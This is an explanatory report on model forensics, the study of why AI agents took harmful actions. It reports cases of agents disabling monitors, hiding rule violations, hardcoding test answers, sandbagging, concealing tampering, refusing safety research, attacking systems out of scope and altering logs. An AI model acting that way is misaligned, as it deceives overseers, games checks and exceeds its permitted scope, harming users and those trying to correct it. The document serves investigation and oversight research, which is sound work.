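# Model forensics: inferring why an AI model acted as it did from its transcripts and internals

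## What model forensics is and why behaviour alone does not show motive

Model forensics is the investigation of why an AI model took a particular action, usually one that looks harmful or deceptive. Investigators read the record of what the model wrote and did, rerun the task under changed conditions, and sometimes measure the model's internal computation. Most of the work is on agents, which are language models that can edit files, run commands or send messages over many steps.

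The standard example is a coding agent at an AI company that damages the code that monitors it. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, begins with an agent that has put a bug in that code; in other versions the agent deletes it. Either looks like sabotage, but the agent could make the same change, line for line, for different reasons. An engineer may have asked it to speed up a slow program, and the agent may have cut the monitoring calls because they caused much of the delay, without working out what they were for. Or the engineer may have asked it to clear out some old logging, meaning one file, and the agent thought the request covered the monitor too. Or the agent may have recognised the monitor and disabled it so that nobody would see its next steps.

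The right remedy depends on why the model acted as it did. If it was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them would probably be enough. If it misread an instruction, the developer can write a clearer one. Neither remedy helps much against an agent that is trying to escape oversight, since it can look for a command that the filter doesn't match. The developer then needs stronger and more expensive controls, perhaps ones that make the model less useful, and has reason to review everything else the agent did. A company that mistakes an error for sabotage wastes money and makes the next alarm harder to believe, while failing to recognize real sabotage leaves the problem in place.

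Model forensics supplies facts to people who must decide which safeguard will suffice, whether the model is likely to do something worse later, and whether the behaviour reflects a lasting disposition or a quirk of one setting. It does not itself stop the bad action or repair the model.

An investigation starts from a transcript, the full record of one run, or complete attempt at a task: the instructions, the model's reasoning and messages, its tool calls and their results. The software picks the model's output at random from a range of likely continuations, so two runs with the same starting point can differ. An agent may break the monitor in one run and leave it alone in the next nine. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and this text is often the investigator's best source of ideas about what happened. Investigators can also study activations, the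 numbers that the neural network computes internally while it processes text, but this requires access to the model itself, which outside investigators often lack.

In model forensics, a motive is a simple factor that helps explain and predict a model's behaviour across many situations. The term does not imply conscious experience. The distinction between mistakes and misalignment follows Shah and colleagues. A harmful action is a mistake if the model did not recognise that it was harmful or unwanted, and misalignment if the model took it knowing that it went against what its user or developer wanted.

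Both definitions depend on what the model recognised, not on its motive or how much damage followed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a new model) discusses runs in which the model finished tasks by aggressive methods that the user would not have endorsed. Anthropic traced them to an overzealous drive to complete the user's goals. That motive is fairly innocent, but it does not settle whether the act was misalignment. Under this definition, it was if the model recognised at the time that the user would object.

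### The name and its short history

Most other uses of "forensics" in the study of AI concern identity. In *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026), the term covers checks that a model is the authorised one, fingerprinting, and records of who held the model and when, although one branch of the paper's taxonomy covers why a model fails. White (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tries to recognise a conversational agent from a few turns of ordinary conversation. An investigator can know which model produced a text without knowing why it acted as it did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) is closer to the subject of this report. It divides post-incident investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and covers what each phase can achieve at each level of access to the system.

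The study of motives under this name is very new. The post by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda appeared by early March 2026 and came out of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They called their work "model incrimination". The team built settings in which models did questionable things unprompted, then tried to find out why. Some models blew the whistle on a company, some deceived people about sabotaged evaluations, some cheated by taking shortcuts, and some sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. The researchers used only black-box methods, which need no access to activations, and judged careful changes to the prompt or surroundings by far their most effective way to test a hypothesis.

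A later version of the same post replaces "model incrimination" with "model forensics", a better description because an investigation may find that a model did nothing wrong. The older term remains in the conference listing of the 2026 paper that followed, *Model Incrimination*, which presents six practice environments and a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about what drove the behaviour. They then test those hypotheses, chiefly by changing the environment and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. There is no ground truth for a model's reasons, so the paper relies on agreement among independent experiments. In one case, it identifies a motive without proving misconduct. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, takes shortcuts because of a real disposition towards less effort, but the team could not show that it believed it was defying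 the user.

Others have begun to automate parts of the process. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an AI investigator agent that starts from a transcript in which a Gemini model misbehaved. The agent rebuilds the scenario as a fixed environment, then reruns the model and adjusts the reconstruction until the behaviour recurs reliably. It then proposes causes and runs controlled experiments to distinguish between them.

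### One act, several motives

The difficulty underneath all this is that many motives lead to one act, and the inference has to run backwards. A line of probability shows how much an act can contribute by itself:

odds of subversion against confusion, after the act = odds before the act × P(act | subversion) / P(act | confusion)

In an invented example, an engineer thinks that confusion is a thousand times more common than subversion among agents working on this code. A subversive agent would break the monitor in 90% of runs, and a confused one in 1%. Seeing the broken monitor therefore multiplies the odds of subversion by 90, but confusion is still about eleven times more likely. A colleague who started at ten to one for confusion would now favour subversion by nine to one. Both have seen the same evidence, and neither has reasoned badly. More examples of the same act may do little to bring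 them together, because one persistent confusion could produce them all. An observation that the two explanations predict differently would help more.

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) gives a rough measure of how hard it is to infer motive from behaviour. It assigned agents one of nine moral profiles, from lawful good to chaotic evil, and trained a neural network to predict each agent's profile from its behaviour. The network was right about a third of the time. On average, it identified evil profiles in 43.0% of cases and good ones in 30.5%. The study attributes this gap to helpful behaviour being consistent with altruistic, conventional and strategic motives, while exploitative behaviour has fewer possible explanations. The results support the claim about helpful behaviour better than the one about exploitative behaviour, since the network identified the neutral evil profile only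 28.0% of the time, less often than two of the three good ones. Real models have no assigned profile to check against, and their harmful acts have turned out to be open to many interpretations.

In one such case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, placed three Claude models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused certain safety tasks, including research on reducing self-preservation in AI systems. A model motivated to preserve itself or its successors might refuse such research. The models' stated reasons were concerns about the direction of the research, their involvement in their own training and the scope of the proposed changes.

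Anthropic later examined similar refusals for its system card on Claude Opus 4.6 and suggested that the model may have mistaken the set-up for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick it into forbidden behaviour, and refused for that reason. If so, the model misread the situation and was not trying to protect anything. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and it concerns a later model than the two that AISI saw refusing. It also differs from the reasons those two models gave, so either their reasons were incomplete or the refusals did not all have the same cause.

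The evidence looked much worse for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that ran a currency-conversion agent adapted from an official tutorial. It was instructed to leave all arithmetic to a calculation tool. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* reports that, after an unexpected response from a tool, the model broke this rule and hid the violation from the user. In its chain of thought, the model had identified the rule, recognised refusal as a permitted alternative, and considered what evaluators would be able to observe. The post calls this "scheming-lite", a term for behaviour consistent with knowingly pursuing misaligned goals.

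A commenter on *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* changed the prompt to tell the model to stop the conversion and flag the problem if any tool seemed corrupted, and the violations disappeared. One interpretation is that the original instructions told the model to complete the conversion and to use the tool, but not what to do if it could not do both. However, the commenter seems to have tested a different model, since they only say they expect the result to carry over to Gemini 3 Pro. This interpretation also does not easily explain the concealment, because a model that breaks a rule when unsure which demand comes first has no obvious reason to hide it. The clarified prompt shows that the violation was easy to prevent, which matters for choosing a remedy, but it is weaker evidence about what the model recognised when it chose to break the rule.

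A third example comes from Kimi K2 Thinking, in a variant of a programming test from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kimi had to improve a prompt so that GPT-3.5, an older model, would solve mathematical problems better in general. It was given a validation set, a small collection of problems for checking progress, and often wrote the answers to those problems into its solution. This produces an excellent score but no general improvement. It looks like reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended. The researchers then changed the software so that Kimi had to note after every turn whether it risked hardcoding answers. The hardcoding stopped, and they concluded that poor judgement had caused it.

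The conclusion is reasonable, since a model determined to game the score could have written a bland note and carried on. But the note both drew the model's attention to the risk and put the question on record, where the model might expect somebody to read the answer. A model that had known all along that it was cheating could stop because it expected to be checked. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need another version of the test that raised the subject without suggesting that anyone was checking.

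Researchers have collected ten cases in which a model's alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. Some of the explanations would not occur to someone reasoning from human behaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes runs in which Gemini misbehaved because it recognised the scenario as a test of its ability to deceive and concluded that it should pass. The ten cases are good evidence that a bad act does not establish a bad motive. Because the researchers chose them to illustrate this, they can't be used to estimate how often bad acts have benign explanations.

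It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake a bad motive for a harmless one. In the discussion under *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a critic argued that the original investigation's experiments on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would lead a reader to blame confusion, whereas further tests pointed to behaviour aimed at getting the model deployed. If a method finds a harmless explanation every time, the models may be harmless or the method may be good at explaining away bad motives, and those findings alone cannot show which. There is some reason to keep considering bad motives, since Anthropic has found advanced models taking harmful actions in simulated scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder.

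### Whether a model has motives at all

Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher, has questioned the assumption made so far that there is a reason to find. A language model may be "split-brained". It may hold a belief at one point in the text and lack it at another, or one part of its computation may drive an act while another part represents the act as wrong. If so, there may be no single answer to what the model really wanted, and describing its motives would mean attributing to it a unity that people have, or at least believe they have.

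There is experimental support for a milder version of this. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, find its way through a maze drawn in text, with a key to collect and a locked door to pass. They estimated what the model believed about its position from its activations, and inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. From these they calculated a gap for every move:

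gap = (expected value of the best available move) − (expected value of the move the model made)

Both expectations are calculated using the model's estimated belief, so a wrong belief alone does not create a gap. A gap appears when the model's move does not fit what it seems to believe and prefer. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. In three illustrative failures, the model walked into a wall even though, when the researchers asked it separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

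Some of the remaining gap may come from the measurement, since a poor estimate of what the model values will make sensible moves look inconsistent. On states held out from the fitting, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues state that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure. Even so, the moves into walls are hard to classify as either mistakes or misalignment. The information was available somewhere in the model, so it was not quite ignorant, but nobody would say that it meant to hit the wall. For the definition of misalignment, "the model knew" has to mean that the model was using that knowledge when it acted. If it means only that the fact could be recovered from the network, the definition will include many ordinary mistakes.

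A model's motive is hard to establish even when the model has written down what it knew. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on the gap between describing and understanding AI behaviour, recounts how OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The agents often noted that the attack was out of scope, but they rarely stopped for that reason.

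A commenter under *Why Did My Model Do That?* took the objection further, using results from the post. When the researchers continued a run by asking Kimi K2 Thinking whether it had been legitimate to read a file containing a secret number, it said yes 80% of the time, but it never did when they presented the same run as somebody else's. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation in 46.9% of runs if a previous instance of itself had done the tampering, and in 7.4% if a whistleblowing developer had. The commenter proposed asking which pattern of reasoning the environment activated, and how easily a change in the environment would dislodge it, instead of asking what the model wants.

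A model's motive is usually taken to mean a simple factor that predicts its behaviour across many contexts, so an investigator does not need to find a wish inside the network. This resembles what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and aims because doing so predicts what it will do. For example, if "it avoids effort" correctly predicts that Kimi will take fewer shortcuts as the honest route gets shorter, then avoiding effort is a motive in this sense. If no short description predicts anything beyond the original incident, the model had no such motive in that incident, and the investigator should report that.

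Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, apply the same standard to explanations in general. A good explanation should help predict what the model will do when the input changes. One of their examples is a coding error by Gemma, a Google model. If misleading parameter names caused the error, new names should prevent it, and anyone with access to the model can rename the parameters and check. They extend the point to claims about belief. When a developer reports that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate", the finding reassures people only because it suggests that the model would have left the permissions alone if it had not held that view. Investigators can try to test this prediction, although a clean test is often hard to design.

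This definition allows evidence to count for or against a claim about motive. It also gives the commenter most of what they asked for, since a map of which settings bring out a behaviour is a set of such predictions. It is less help with the rest of the objection, because two motives may predict the same behaviour in every situation an investigator has tried but different behaviour in an untested one, which is likely to be the situation with the highest stakes. The definition also doesn't specify how many contexts are enough, or how to extrapolate from one to another when the model's "motive" may be a loose bundle of habits.

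Misalignment, as defined here, requires the model to have known it was doing wrong, in addition to a factor that predicts its behaviour. An investigator can test for this knowledge with predictions too, for instance that a model which knows it has done wrong will cover its tracks if it gets the chance. But if a model calls an act legitimate when it did it and illegitimate when another did, it is unclear what the model knew. It can also be unclear whose motive an investigator has found. Developers train a language model to play a character, the helpful assistant that users talk to, but the underlying network may influence the text in ways that have little to do with that character. If Claude blackmails someone in a simulation, finding a motive that predicts the blackmail does not settle whether the assistant is unethical in general or the underlying network was completing a familiar kind of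 story.

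## Preserving the records and reproducing the behaviour

To test a prediction about what a model would do under other conditions, investigators must first be able to recreate the original ones, and often they can't. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post that accompanies *Model Incrimination*, describes what a company needs to have in place before such an incident. The company must monitor its internal coding agents without raising many false alarms, since each investigation takes a lot of labour, and it must be able to replicate the incidents it flags. The post calls replication "far from given" and says it requires at least the message history and snapshots of the file system.

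### What to save

Every investigation needs the complete message history, in order. If part of it is missing, the investigator can't tell what information the model had when it acted, or restart the run from the middle, which requires the exact text up to that point.

The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is easy to overlook because users rarely see it. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use the case in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* to show how a prompt can cause an incident. An investigator with only the conversations could not have tested whether the system prompt was the cause.

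Companies also need to keep the raw chain of thought. Many products show users only a summary, which can omit a passing remark showing that the model recognised a monitor as such. Without the raw text, investigators lose their best source of hypotheses and cannot restart the model partway through its reasoning.

The exact model version matters because developers often update a model without changing its name. If the bad behaviour doesn't appear in a rerun on the newer version, the update may have removed it. The sampling settings matter too, because they control how random the output is. The main one is temperature. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and raising the temperature makes other choices more common, so a rerun at the wrong temperature can give the wrong rate of bad behaviour. Saving the random seed, the number that starts the random choices,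 also helps, but it seldom guarantees an identical run. Servers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences, and one of these can change a word and then everything after it. Investigators therefore usually try to reproduce how often something happens rather than one particular run.

A file-system snapshot should be taken before the agent starts work. An agent might, for example, delete a monitoring script whose first line is an old comment calling it temporary logging. The comment might explain the deletion, but it is gone from the folder the agent leaves behind. Without the snapshot, investigators can read the transcript but can't rebuild the task to test whether the agent would have kept the script if the comment had been removed.

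Investigators need tool results to tell whether a model made up false information or passed it on from a tool, and to replay the tool's replies in a rerun. Ezell and colleagues also want a record of each tool's version, its errors, and its state before, during and after the agent used it. In their example, an agent's log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show that somebody had agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

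These requirements come from a wider framework for incident analysis, which Ezell and colleagues based on methods from fields such as aviation. They sort causes into three kinds:

- System factors are choices in development, such as the training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools.
- Contextual factors are conditions at the time, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hostile instructions.
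- Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. For example, a coding agent that is adding payments to a website may overlook existing code, or misunderstand what a subscription involves and never write the code for recurring bills.

The framework links each kind of record to the causes it can help test. System prompts and change logs can help test for system factors, and user prompts and tool records can help test for contextual ones. The model's reasoning, responses and actions can help test for all three kinds of cause, which is a strong reason to save them first.

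The framework is less useful for identifying motive. Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot may have failed to distinguish those instructions from a trusted request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The framework classes both as cognitive errors, although only the first would be a mistake in the sense used in model forensics. Public information was not enough to determine which occurred. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

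Complete logs contain private information and cost money to store, so companies delete them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. The proposed compromise is to keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation begins, and keep logs longer when agents do risky work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Incident reports could include redacted logs, and investigators could get the full versions on request.

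Old transcripts can reveal incidents that were missed at the time. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began rereading transcripts of its own evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes what Anthropic found, including a false tip about an unsolved homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to the Philadelphia police. The police system had flagged the tip as spam, so the incident might well have stayed unknown without the transcript.

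A log is also poor evidence if the agent under investigation could have edited it. In October 2026 METR argued that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, that means storing logs where the agent has no permission to change them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work with altered transcripts and missing data.

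### Rebuilding the setting

If an agent worked only on local files, an investigator can restore the snapshot, install the same versions of the tools and run the agent again. Repeating a run is much harder if the agent searched the web, queried a company database or sent emails. The web pages and the database will have changed since, and a rerun would send the emails again.

The simplest solution is replay, in which the software returns the recorded result whenever the agent repeats a call from the original run. This works until the agent makes a new call, which may be only a few steps in. After that, investigators can build a working copy of the service and fill it with invented data, which is slow but gives consistent answers. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model simulate the tool's replies instead. The model would read the tool's documentation and the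 recorded calls, then write what the tool would probably have returned.

The simulator may list a file in one reply and report it missing ten calls later. An agent that notices the contradiction may conclude that it is in a test and behave differently for that reason. The simulator may also grant requests that the real system refused. Suppose the real database refused the agent's request, and the agent then went looking for somebody else's password. If the simulator grants that request, the agent never has to decide whether to get round a refusal. And if the simulator's instructions describe the incident, its replies may contain hints that lead the agent to repeat it.

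Investigators can catch some of these faults by giving the simulator the calls from the original run and comparing its replies with the recorded ones. Before they test any hypothesis, they should also rerun the unedited task and read a sample of the transcripts for signs that the agent realised the set-up was simulated.

If the behaviour recurs, that is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the reconstruction is faithful. The AI investigator used on Gemini models adjusts its reconstruction until the behaviour recurs reliably, and one of those adjustments could give the model a new reason to misbehave. Investigators also can't tell from a single incident how often the agent would have misbehaved in the original setting. If it misbehaves in 60% of runs in the reconstruction, the original setting may have been just as provocative, or the reconstruction may contain some pressure that the original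 lacked.

Anthropic has since moved some of its evaluations offline and rebuilt others so that they don't reach live websites, according to Engadget. Anthropic made these changes to prevent harm, but they should also make the next incident easier to reproduce.

### How many reruns are enough

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Kimi K2 Thinking used a forbidden workaround in 13% of runs of one coding task. Suppose an investigator sees 13 bad runs in 100. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 21%, so the true rate could be 1.5 times the measured one.

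Seeing no bad runs doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is about 3%, so a rate of 3% is still just compatible with 100 clean runs. With only ten reruns, a model that misbehaves 13% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of behaving well every time, and an investigator who stopped there might wrongly report that the incident could not be reproduced. If the behaviour occurs once in a thousand runs, it takes about 3,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Restarting from late in the transcript may then be the only practical option.

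It takes more runs to compare two conditions, for example with and without a suspicious instruction. An approximate formula for the number of runs in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two conditions. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). To distinguish 65% from 35%, an investigator needs 7.84 × 0.455 / 0.09, or about 40 runs per condition. Distinguishing 13% from 8% takes 7.84 × 0.1867 / 0.0025, or nearly 600 per condition. Long agent runs are expensive, so many investigations can detect only large effects, and "no significant difference" may just mean too few runs.

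These calculations are valid only if the runs are independent and nobody chose them for their results. The original incident should not count towards the rate, because the investigator noticed it because it was bad. The interval also applies only to the setting that the investigator reran. A hundred runs of one prompt give a decent estimate for that prompt but little evidence of how the model behaves when another user words the request differently.

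### What each level of access permits

Only the developer can run many of these tests. The table shows what an investigator can do with increasing levels of access. The weights are the learned numbers that define a model, and checkpoints are copies of them saved during training.

| Access | What an investigator can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Check whether the developer's explanation fits the quoted passages, and propose others | What the developer left out, and how often the behaviour occurs |
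| Full transcripts with raw reasoning | Trace what the model had read and written before each step | Whether removing a suspected cause changes the behaviour |
| Reruns of the original model | Measure rates, edit the prompt or environment, restart midway | The model's internal computation |
| Weights | Read and alter activations | Which part of training produced the tendency |
| Training data and checkpoints | Look for similar episodes in training, compare earlier versions, retrain without suspect data | Little in principle, but retraining is very expensive |

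Investigators don't always reach these levels in order. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking or DeepSeek R1, but not their full training data. An outsider can usually run the public version of a closed commercial model, but can't see its raw reasoning or use the developer's internal tools. A contracted investigator may have thousands of internal transcripts but no permission to rerun the model that produced them.

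METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on July 28, 2026, proposes what outside investigators should be able to do. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. Independent researchers would lead these deeper investigations or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

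METR first wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. Investigators would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts can answer much of this, but the last question needs reruns because it concerns situations that never arose.

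The proposal also covers root causes. Investigators would check whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, whether the developer's planned fix would remove its cause, and whether it was strengthened by particular runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outcomes over others. For this, METR asks for complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, AI classifiers that search the training data for similar incidents, and permission to run every model involved. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

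METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones so that the public gets basic facts sooner. The first stage alone could produce a good account of the motive. Knowing which training rewarded a behaviour also lets investigators tell whether the developer is about to produce the same tendency in its next model.

### What developers have allowed

The first big test of outside access fell well short of this. OpenAI limited the investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week of the agents' activity, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators spent a total of six days on site.

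METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact that data, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In this second review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Neither review was an incident investigation, but they show how much the terms of a review affect what readers can conclude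 when an outside reviewer agrees with the company.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have broadly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely, while those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

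OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six at the company for four months, with access to selected models, checkpoints and training data. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that it declined. These terms allow serious research, but a developer that chooses which staff and data investigators can access can still, without redacting anything, steer them away from the worst evidence.

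All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes the agency they took as an example, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for its investigations. At a Senate hearing on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents, but the senators did not agree on next steps (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

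In October the US administration told AI companies to notify those affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems. *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article from The Insider, calls this both an appeal and an obligation, so its legal force is unclear. The article mentions no duty to preserve transcripts.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the Act's code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues quote, asked for a root-cause analysis and for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a company that had kept few records would only have to report the little of that chain it could reconstruct.

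## Reading transcripts to form hypotheses

Once the behaviour recurs, the investigator has perhaps a hundred runs of the same task, including some in which the model behaved badly. The investigator then reads the chains of thought from these runs for possible explanations. *Model Incrimination* notes that a chain of thought does not always faithfully reflect what drove the model.

### How to read a set of runs

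Singh and colleagues recommend reading many runs by hand. They found language models helpful for this, but believe the best understanding comes from reading the transcripts rather than a model's summaries. With thousands of transcripts, investigators have to leave much of the reading to AI analysts, but they can still read a random sample in full.

Runs that ended well matter as much as runs that ended badly. In one of the team's practice settings, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files it found a legal review, which revealed that the main client was using the product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In some runs Kimi told the investors, and in others it polished the email and kept quiet. In the silent runs it also noticed the abuse and called it very serious, but then decided that its job was only to make the pitch compelling and that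 disclosure was a matter for the company's leaders. Somebody who read only the runs with disclosure might wrongly conclude that Kimi speaks up whenever it notices human rights abuse.

The comparison also weakens the explanation that Kimi spoke up because nobody else would catch the problem. The instructions said that people did not often review the logs, and Kimi mentioned this in a run where it disclosed the surveillance. But it also mentioned this in runs where it stayed silent, so the lack of review can't explain the difference alone, though it may matter in combination with something else. Singh and colleagues call this an enabling factor, a condition that leads a model to act on a concern it already has, and distinguish it from the motives that produce the concern.

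For each run, the reader should note how the model understood the situation, including what it thought the user wanted. The reader should also note which options the model considered, including any it rejected, because a model that considered an honest option and rejected it knew that the option existed. If the model changed direction, the reader should note where it did so and what it had just read. Counting how often each remark occurs in good and bad runs also helps, since a vivid remark is easy to remember but may be rare.

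A note becomes useful when it implies something that could turn out to be false. The table gives some examples.

| What the model wrote | Hypothesis | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5: leaving out the client would mislead investors | It wants to protect investors | It will disclose less often to people with no money at stake |
| Kimi K2.5: helping this company would be ethically wrong | It objects to the surveillance | It will disclose about equally often to any outsider |
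| Kimi K2.5: disclosure is a decision for the company's leaders | It defers to authority | It will disclose more often if the leaders have left the decision to it |
| DeepSeek R1: an earlier instance of the same model chose to deceive | It wants to be consistent with itself | It will deceive less often if somebody else did the tampering |

R1 found a note in which an earlier instance admitted replacing an evaluation's questions with trivial ones to hinder the development of autonomous weapons. R1 hid the tampering, reasoning that as the same model it "must be consistent with the previous instance's actions". Few people would have thought of self-consistency as a motive before reading R1's transcripts. R1 deceived much less often when a developer had done the tampering, as this hypothesis predicts.

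Reading also suggested that R1 deliberately failed an arithmetic test to satisfy the user. Its reasoning kept returning to what the user wanted, and it sometimes concluded that the user wanted a low score. Self-preservation was also a plausible motive, because a document in the test's folder stated that a model scoring above 50% would undergo unlearning, which is training to remove a skill, and that the company would not deploy it. When Singh and colleagues rewrote the materials to make clear that nobody was asking for a low score, R1's rate of deliberate failure fell from 60.5% to 4.2%.

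The transcript alone could not have settled this. In the example the team reproduces, R1's reasoning includes the question of whether it is supposed "to avoid being too good at arithmetic", which sounds like confusion. Several paragraphs later it includes "The goal is to be deployed", which a suspicious reader could quote as a confession. Long chains of thought move between many ideas, so an investigator looking for support for one theory will usually find some.

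Researchers can sometimes measure a pattern they first noticed while reading transcripts. In another setting, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number from unreliable clues, and could cheat by reading the file that contained it. The team noticed that runs that led to cheating tended to begin with thoughts about the rules and the grading. They had another model score the first ten paragraphs of each run from 1 to 5 for this kind of thinking, and cheating became more common with each higher score. This shows a pattern across all the runs rather than in a few memorable quotations, though it doesn't prove that such thoughts cause cheating.

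### Why the chain of thought can mislead

A model can use information that never appears in the text it writes. Its chain of thought may omit a cause of its action, or give a reason that it produced only after it had effectively made its choice. Training can also change what a model tends to write down.

Researchers usually measure omissions by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as the cause and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it:

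acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether models acknowledged using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The Anthropic study also found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. This is a more serious problem for investigators, because reward hacking is one of the behaviours they most often need to explain.

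Young repeated the hint experiment on twelve models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Five presented the wrong answer as a Stanford professor's preference, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, the contents of an answer key, what the automated grader expected, or information from unauthorised access. The sixth only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 hinted runs. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

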